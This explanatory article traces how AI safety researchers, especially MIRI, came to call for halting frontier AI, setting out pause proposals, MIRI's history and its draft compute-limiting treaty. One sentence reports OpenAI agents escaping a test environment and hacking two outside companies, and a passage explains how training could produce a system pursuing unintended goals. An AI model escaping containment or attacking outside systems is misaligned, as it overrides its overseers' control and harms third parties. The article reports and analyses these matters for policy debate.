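# AI safety researchers and organisations that came to endorse halting frontier AI

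## What is a call to halt frontier AI, and what did safety researchers ask for before?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of this work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of the leading companies say they want to build superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would pursue what its makers intend. This problem is called alignment, as is the research on it.

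A call to halt frontier AI is a demand that its development stop with no fixed end date, usually by agreement between governments. Some of the people who now make that demand spent years on alignment research or worked at frontier AI companies. Others from the same circles ask for much less, and outsiders easily confuse these demands. In 2023, forecasters, activists and researchers, nearly all of whom thought AI dangerous, held an online debate about pausing it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found that they could not agree on what "pause" meant. David Manheim, one of the participants, said afterwards that many opponents had opposed something different from what supporters proposed.

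### Who stops, what stops, what triggers it, what ends it

Those four questions are enough to tell the main demands apart.

| Demand | Who stops | What stops | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral stop | One company | Its own training of stronger models | Its own judgement, for instance after an accident | Its own judgement |
| Conditional pause | All leading developers | Work on stronger models | Credible evidence that the others are stopping too | Left open |
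| Capacity to slow down | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | A later decision | A later decision |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Everyone | Only the building of superintelligence | Nothing further: the ban would apply at once | Scientific consensus on safety, plus public support |
| Indefinite international halt | States that sign, and every developer inside them | Training above a set size, and some research | The agreement's entry into force | No date: it lasts until development can go on without catastrophic risk |

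A developer can stop without anyone else's agreement, and at least one has. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alexander described a planned version, the surgical pause, in which the leading developer waits until dangerous AI is close and then uses its whole lead for safety work. If China were two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. But Alexander said the developer might not know how close the danger is or how long its lead is. Anthropic objects, according to Fudan University's summary, that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and does not get the safety it stopped for.

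The conditional pause is an answer to that objection. Stop The AI Race (2026), a protest group, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to commit to stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors verifying that they had stopped. An executive could make this promise in good faith and still keep building for years, because no laboratory would have to stop if even one rival refused.

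People who ask for the capacity to slow down are not asking anyone to stop, even conditionally. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, or deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the tools are for use "if it ever becomes necessary". One signatory at OpenAI added, "I'm not in favor of stopping", in a comment quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A signature on this statement is therefore weak evidence that someone wants a halt.

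A prohibition of superintelligence and an international halt would both bind everyone and have no end date, but they would stop different things. The signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence want nobody to build it until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be safe. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who signed it, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it would leave ordinary AI alone. He added that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years off should expect the ban to change little in the meantime. The policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed, saying he could not see how existing research would continue in practice if safety had to be proven first. How clearly the two demands differ therefore depends on which research counts as possibly leading to superintelligence, and the statement does not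 define this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft for the United States and China, with other countries to follow. The treaty would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which would outlaw the kind of work that companies now do every month. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than ten times that limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that there were about 30 such models by 2025.

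Some proposals fall between these types. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". Companies would keep moving towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### Why so few people asked for any of this before 2023

For most of the field's history, people who worried about AI risk researched alignment (as MIRI did), advised AI companies or took jobs inside them. Few campaigned to slow the technology down. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, described this reluctance in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022). She reported that the people around her were glad to avoid speeding AI up but had dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it, though she allowed that she had seen only one corner of a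 large community. She was puzzled that colleagues who had been willing to attempt a superhuman machine of perfect goodness thought it delusional to try to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

She collected their reasons and answered most of them. The one with the most weight was the arms race. If safety-minded people slow AI down, the argument runs, they will mainly slow the United States and its more careful companies, and somebody reckless will finish first. Grace replied with a small game. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. She then changed the rules so that any building at all destroys what both players have, and changed them again so that it does so half the time. Her rules give these payoffs:

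| | No risk of ruin | 50% risk of ruin | Certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds alone | Builder 9, other −10 | Builder −1, other −10 | Builder −11, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −6 each | −11 each |

With no risk of ruin, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, which makes the game a true arms race. If ruin is certain, building is the worse choice even against an opponent who is building. At a 50% risk, each side should do what the other does. The same payoffs imply an arms race below a 45% chance of ruin, a copying game between 45% and 90%, and a game in which nobody should build above 90%. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up, so these percentages don't apply to the real world. But the game does show that "we are in a race" is partly a claim about how dangerous the technology is. A conditional pause suits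 the copying game, because each side would rather stop as long as it can see that the other has stopped.

Grace also tried a richer model, in which players divide their effort between safety and capability, and some of each player's safety work helps the other. In one case, the opponent puts no effort into safety, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of your safety work carries over to the opponent. It is still best to put all your effort into safety and lose the race, because the opponent winning with half of your safety work is better than you winning with none. She called these models flawed, and claimed only that they were better than the intuition that one must obviously race. When a friend objected that the other side might have worse values, or might lock in foolish ones permanently, she agreed that this seemed complicated and said she would need paper to work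 it out.

Another reason was that coordination on this scale looked hopeless. Grace thought people were picturing a world government when they should have been picturing ordinary restraint. No treaty is needed to stop people eating sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. Many countries have avoided human cloning and editing the genes of babies without any explicit bargain, although both have obvious value. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that valuable technologies can be delayed for a long time. The comparison with sand is weaker, since it works only if nearly everyone already agrees that the thing is bad for them, and people did not agree about AI. Grace replied that persuasion is easier than her colleagues assumed. She cited a survey in which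 the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI. She also guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring a decent slowdown. She returned to the subject in April 2026 in *An easy coordination problem?*, still asking what exactly was supposed to make coordination difficult.

Safety researchers also knew the people building AI, often liked them, and hoped that this goodwill would get the builders to listen. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quoted, expected that a push for regulation would fail and lead AI researchers to see safety people as enemies and Luddites. Grace objected to her colleagues calling such a push "defecting". She argued that the builders do not want to destroy the world either, and that if people really feared punishment, they should say so. She also pointed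 out that many people outside the safety community had a stake in the matter and no such friendships to lose.

She answered the objection that a delay would gain only a few years by saying that a few years are valuable, because research continues, politics shifts, and public opinion can change as fast as it did in February 2020. She also replied to those who feared ignorant regulators that such regulators routinely slow things down without trying. She did not claim to have refuted two other arguments. The first was that fast progress now might be safer, either because it would be smoother or because safety research works better on more advanced systems. The second was that a careful person might do more good in the room where AI is built. She doubted the second, since a machine with bad values will do the same harm whoever switches it on, but wrote that she would "still pay a lot to be in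 the room to try".

In the essay's notes, Grace quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on why restraint by the leading companies would not be enough. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that joint restraint would only delay this unless hardware and software progress both came to a severe halt worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned such a halt as an exception that showed how bad the situation was, but MIRI later proposed something close to it as policy.

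Grace tentatively favoured trying to slow AI down, but could "go either way" on particular measures and mainly wanted people to stop ruling it out.

### Two statements in 2023

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that did ask for a stop. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use. The Decoder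 reported that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and a few DeepMind researchers signed early. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, also signed, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories.

Few specialists wanted exactly what the March 2023 letter requested, a plain six-month pause. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend one, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought that the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might resume with a jump, and the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply.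 Alexander described the letter as a compromise that people signed to show support for one of the positions it fell between. A signature therefore shows that someone favoured some deliberate slowing, but not much about which kind.

The second statement, published on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the organisers' preamble, which said the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The signatories did not call for anyone to stop anything, so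 none of the four questions has an answer here. The Center for AI Safety later said that it had meant to establish a consensus about risk, whereas the March letter called for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

A person could believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a six-month pause in 2023 was a bad idea, as Mowshowitz did. He refused to sign the March letter but gladly signed the May statement. Bengio signed both. OpenAI disagreed with the March signatories mostly about timing. The company had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. The March letter quoted that sentence and added, "That point is now."

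Mowshowitz was at first pleased that the March letter existed, but later thought he had been wrong to be. Writing as thezvi, he said that for years afterwards people used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, assuming that anyone who feared extinction must have wanted the pause.

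## Why did MIRI give up alignment research as its main work?

MIRI now wants a treaty to stop frontier AI, but it was founded to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They assumed that a mind smarter than a human's would also be more moral, so they wanted one built as soon as possible. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a machine friendly, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, gave this account in MIRI's strategy update of January 2024. He also announced that MIRI would now put policy and communications first, and that research would probably rank below them.

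In the twenty years between those two turns, MIRI tried several ways of working on alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mostly built communities of people who cared about existential risk and about reasoning well. In 2013 they shifted their focus to mathematical research, and from 2017 to 2020 they put most of their effort into a programme that involved much more engineering. They stayed out of politics. In 2018 Anna Salamon, a board member, wrote in MIRI's defence that it sat "reclusively off by itself" and mostly left politics and outreach to others.

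### What the two research programmes tried to do

The mathematical programme, Agent Foundations, covered the theory of agents, or systems that pursue goals. Simple models put the agent outside its world, like a player looking down at a Go board. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. It would have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against each other. MIRI's mathematicians wanted to describe such a system formally.

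They did not expect the results to tell anyone how to build a safe AI. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can learn to think about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out the necessary concepts. Soares thought that words such as "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

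The team studied whether an AI that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that made it safe. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, treats this as a question of when one intelligence can trust another that it cannot predict in detail. Logical induction, one of the team's results, concerned how a reasoner could sensibly call a mathematical statement "probably" true before anyone has proved it.

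Soares used evolution to explain why such abstract work might matter. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so people could also build a general AI without understanding it. But evolution selected for passing on genes, and it produced humans, who use birth control. Soares feared a similar mismatch in modern AI, which developers train by gradient descent, a method that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. A system could score well throughout training while pursuing something its developers never chose.

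In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be just as broadly applicable, but whose workings people could understand and steer from the start. The staff tested their intuitions by writing experimental software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Soares admitted that their algorithms would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. Part of the appeal was that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas Agent Foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI kept most of the work private for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence.

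MIRI's researchers were hopeful in 2018. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and he thought it very possible that they would clear up enough confusion before anyone built a general AI.

### "Largely failed"

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was flawed. He gave up on it partly because progress was slow. Alignment researchers are working to a deadline, he argued, so they should drop a line of work that is moving too slowly and look for one with a real chance of being ready for the first general AI. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying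 theory.

So his verdict was as much about time as about whether the ideas were right. Outsiders could not judge for themselves, because most of the work was unpublished. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal view called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk", because people across AI now use its ideas when they discuss agency. The employee said a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

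The failure alone does not explain the turn to policy. The December 2020 update listed three possible futures for MIRI, all of them in research: hosting a wider range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or continuing the old theories in another form. After losing faith in its own alignment proposals, the leadership also remained pessimistic about most other people's.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It continued its existing research on a smaller scale, argued with other researchers and wrote up its bleak views. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone." On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, described the post as ostensibly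 an April Fool's joke.

### Why a shutdown began to look like the better bet

In March 2023, the same month that the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME magazine. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement that governments would enforce, and he was prepared to see them use force. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, demands such as military strikes on rogue data centres have made him one of the most controversial figures in the AI debate.

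The article reached far more people than MIRI's research had. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky had also given a long interview to the podcast *Bankless* that February, and the response to both surprised his colleagues. They had expected people without technical training to dismiss the idea of extinction from AI, but many reacted sensibly.

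In the January 2024 update, Bourgon explained MIRI's change of strategy, beginning with how little time seemed to be left. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. Bourgon thought that humanity's understanding of alignment was vastly short of what it needed to be in that time. He said that little progress had been made anywhere, including at MIRI, and that most of the field was working on something other than the core difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also turned out stronger than some of the team had expected, which made it more plausible to them that somebody could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas, leaving researchers even less time.

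MIRI became a little more hopeful about politics as it grew less hopeful about research. Bourgon pointed to the reception of the TIME article, public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the May 2023 statement on extinction. He had also attended a Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom, and senators and their staff took notes, which nobody at MIRI would have predicted at the start of the year.

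This is better evidence that people were paying attention than that they agreed. People who think a magazine article is absurd can still bring it a week of traffic, and a senator who asks about doom has not committed to supporting any legislation. MIRI did not claim otherwise. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he and his colleagues knew of seemed even less likely to work.

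MIRI was therefore choosing between poor options. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody once gave alignment research a 5% chance of averting disaster and an international halt a 1% chance, and now gives research 1% and a halt 3%. That person should switch to working on a halt, even though they expect it to fail. MIRI's judgement had changed in this way. Until recently, it had put much more hope in a technical route, in which an aligned AI would somehow help to stop the spread of dangerous ones, because the obstacles to a treaty were so plain. MIRI still thinks governments are unlikely to agree to a halt, so a critic has to show that some other plan has a better chance, or that campaigning for a halt damages the other plans.

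Bourgon also argued that campaigning was worthwhile even if governments refused at first, because a serious accident short of extinction might change their minds, and they would then need laws and precedents to build on. So where there was no political will for a moratorium, MIRI would ask for an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop AI development if governments later decide to.

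A halt also needs a plan for what follows it, because MIRI does not want to prevent superintelligence for ever. Its leaders say it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. But Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They would first make humans cleverer, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Other staff were more hopeful about ordinary research. Readers who asked why MIRI did not fund human enhancement itself were told that encouraging others to do so probably made more sense.

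### Asking for nothing less than a shutdown

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published the plan for the new work in May 2024. The objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and she wrote that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, but MIRI rejected this advice. They wanted her to stay close to views politicians already found respectable, and to build credibility without risking it by seeming strange.

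Her main reason was that legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, which would leave a law meant to prevent extinction too weak to prevent it. She argued that they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they really believed the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children, and that a softened message could not produce that belief. She also thought that audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Plenty of other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and she wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public.

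Duleba accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while, but it would keep a reputation for saying what it meant. She also made one smaller request, for an off switch, which MIRI could put to governments and laboratories while it kept arguing for a shutdown. This left MIRI some room to work with people it had not convinced.

The plan's intended audience was policymakers and their staff, the advisers they trust (especially those with national security backgrounds), and the general public. It did not depend on persuading most AI experts, which Duleba did not expect to do. She ruled out organising protests, though some staff joined them as individuals. She also ruled out building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most, it would be too late. She wanted a spokesperson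 other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck. The projects she listed included a short book for general readers, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025.

### Objections from inside and around MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, disagreed with the new priorities and said so in a footnote to the January 2024 update. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought that beyond that, research was MIRI's comparative advantage. She wanted to hire more empirical researchers and direct their work towards regulation, for instance towards safety standards and what a regulator should measure. She thought government science advisers and decision-makers at the laboratories still needed strong technical arguments, ideally backed by data, while MIRI was offering the public philosophical ones. She expected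 persuading those people and building a consensus among researchers to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI partly accommodated her view. Early in 2024 it put her in charge of a new technical governance team, which studied how rules for AI could be specified, monitored and enforced. The team examined the laboratories' own safety policies, answered official consultations and looked for better standards. It started with two people and planned to reach five to eight by the end of the year. Her caution about quick regulation has been justified so far. Two years into the new strategy, MIRI (2025) found its talks with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, but wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before world leaders started coordinating a response. This doesn't show whether the heads of the laboratories would have been easier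 to persuade.

Some readers of the update on LessWrong, a forum with many alignment researchers, thought MIRI had given up on theory too soon. One pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. In the same way, physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never made the last step. When Albert Einstein did, it looked sudden to most of the world. This reader thought somebody could solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and wanted more support for people with unusual approaches.

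The history shows that a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often that happens, since nobody remembers the problems that looked stuck and stayed stuck. Still, the objection is right about a weak point in MIRI's case. Soares had said he could not tell whether the 2017 programme failed because of the theory or because of how his team went about it. If the team was at fault, the failure is poor evidence about what other people could do.

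Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing with MIRI about its strategy since at least 2011, worried instead about its credibility. He thought that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and there seemed to be progress within a few years, it would lose too much credibility to switch to other warnings. This would happen even if the progress was illusory, because most people could not tell the difference. Everyone else who had called for a pause might also lose credibility by association. Dai put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about one half, and the chance of catastrophe even if alignment succeeded at about the same, which he thought more than enough to justify a pause. But he thought nobody could be as sure as MIRI seemed to be, this far ahead of time, about how hard alignment is. He added that in earlier years MIRI had been overconfident about how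 quickly it could solve alignment itself.

Another commenter, orthonormal, answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if alignment turns out to be easier, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed in almost the same words. They were comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without it. They added that MIRI claims less when it talks to governments than its leaders believe. Policymakers can fairly easily confirm that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leading experts see a serious chance of failure. It is much harder to confirm that a solution is generations away, so MIRI did not rest its whole case on that claim.

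Dai suggested other messages, such as that humans cannot yet be trusted with godlike powers. The MIRI side thought this would backfire. They expected officials who heard that the danger lies in bad people using superintelligence to conclude that somebody can control it, and to race to get it to the right people first.

The exchange leaves Dai's point about uncertainty largely unrefuted. Modest public claims give MIRI some protection if alignment research goes better than expected, but less than Dai wanted, because Yudkowsky's stronger claims are also public and opponents will quote them.

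Other critics doubted that MIRI had much credibility to lose. One reader of the communications strategy complained that MIRI's researchers almost never make predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks and expected general AI to come from a small group writing a self-improving program. In the fundraiser discussion, a MIRI employee replied that the method of building AI had never mattered to the argument. It is easy to know that a strong chess program will win even when its next moves are hard to guess. The critics had a fair answer to this kind of reply, which was that scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also say what to expect in 2040.

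A few people found the news discouraging. One wrote that MIRI had demoralised young researchers who might have solved the problem. Another agreed that it was demoralising, but did not blame an organisation that had seriously tried for five or ten years.

### What became of the researchers

MIRI began scaling back alignment research in late 2020, when some of the staff from the 2017 programme left and others tried to rescue parts of it. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it legally part of MIRI as a separate group with its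 own funding, but decided against both.

One commenter asked why a group campaigning for a pause would drop the very research that a pause is meant to allow time for. A MIRI staff member answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that the leadership did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought the world was better off for having that work. Another commenter drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team. He had come to think that the researchers would do better in an organisation that believed in their work.

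The change was abrupt for the researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He planned to carry on with the same questions, partly on small monthly donations from readers, and to do more of the work in public. Years of secret work had left him feeling burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he had never been clear what. He also thought secrecy had slowed the research down, because nobody outside could respond to it. ALTER (2024) reported that Alex Appel went to ALTER-US, a project that supports mathematical safety research. Appel had worked on a MIRI-backed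 theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider.

By December 2024 MIRI was saying that alignment research, both at MIRI and in the wider field, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported a little of this work. A year later, about seven people at MIRI worked full time on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI's Technical Governance Team was still publishing research in September 2026, when it posted a guide on the *MIRI TGT Blog* to compute verification, which means checking what other people's AI chips are doing.

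## What halt does MIRI propose, and who pays for the campaign?

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft of the treaty it wants governments to sign. Scher and colleagues wrote it article by article and gave precedents, mostly from arms control. They call its numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. They also present it as one way to carry out the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though it would stop far more than that call mentions. Nobody can tell in advance how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, so each country would also promise to stop the work that leads towards one.

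### Who would join

MIRI's proposed halt would begin with the United States and China. They would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Either government could therefore block a loosening or a permanent tightening of the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits alone, but only for thirty days.

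Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else had to, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the treaty has to cover every country that might build frontier AI. The main inducement to join is access to hardware, because members would generally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Countries that still held out could face sanctions.

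Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status complicates any treaty that includes China. The drafters point to how Taiwan handles nuclear material. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

MIRI keeps a memo of Chinese official statements, last updated in October 2026, as evidence that Beijing has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Those statements do not show that Beijing would accept American inspectors in its data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the Chinese nor the American government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

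### Which training runs would be banned

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Scher and colleagues propose limiting FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit those abilities directly. Their draft sets separate limits for initial training and for further training of an existing model.

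| Size of run | Initial training | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

A company that trained a new model for six days on 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, at the drafters' assumed efficiency of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. That is 50 times the level at which monitoring starts and half the level at which the ban starts. The company would first have to show the technical body its code and data, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing. The company would break the treaty if the run continued beyond about twelve days, or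 if it spent those six days improving a model it already had.

The limit on further training is lower because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not recall those copies, but they could stop people from making large improvements to them while still letting people use the models as they are. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

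DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below existing models because better methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount of computation. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of existing warships.

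### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and register it at a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model, but a banned training run would be impractically slow.

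Companies would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

Large sites are easy to find because they use a lot of land and power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China's emerging supply chain is an exception.

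Inspectors would then have to distinguish training new models from inference, which means running existing ones. They could use cameras and power readings, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training, as developers did it in 2025, needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow inference. If inspectors could not be sure what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

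### Why research would have to stop too

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but include them because better methods would otherwise defeat the limits on training. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match the ability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed by as much as years of gradual progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

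The problem may be worse than the draft assumes. A month after publishing it, the MIRI Technical Governance Team posted an analysis suggesting that the yearly fall might be sixtyfold for developers matching abilities others have already reached. At that rate, the gap between the two thresholds would close in less than fourteen months.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading one training run across many small sites. The treaty's technical body would prohibit some of this work and allow the rest under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on a single application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. The drafters expect the restrictions to do little damage outside AI, but admit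 that they might have to be broad within it.

They think the research restrictions are enforceable because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Checking what people are thinking about would still be much harder than counting chips, and the technical body would often have to judge whether a technique developed for one application also improves AI in general.

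### What if a country cheats?

A government could sign the treaty and carry on developing AI in secret. Because it would run the search for chips on its own territory, it could leave some off the register. Scher and colleagues accept that registration alone might not give other countries enough assurance, so they add short-notice inspections, spying and rewards for whistleblowers. A secret project would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff from all of these.

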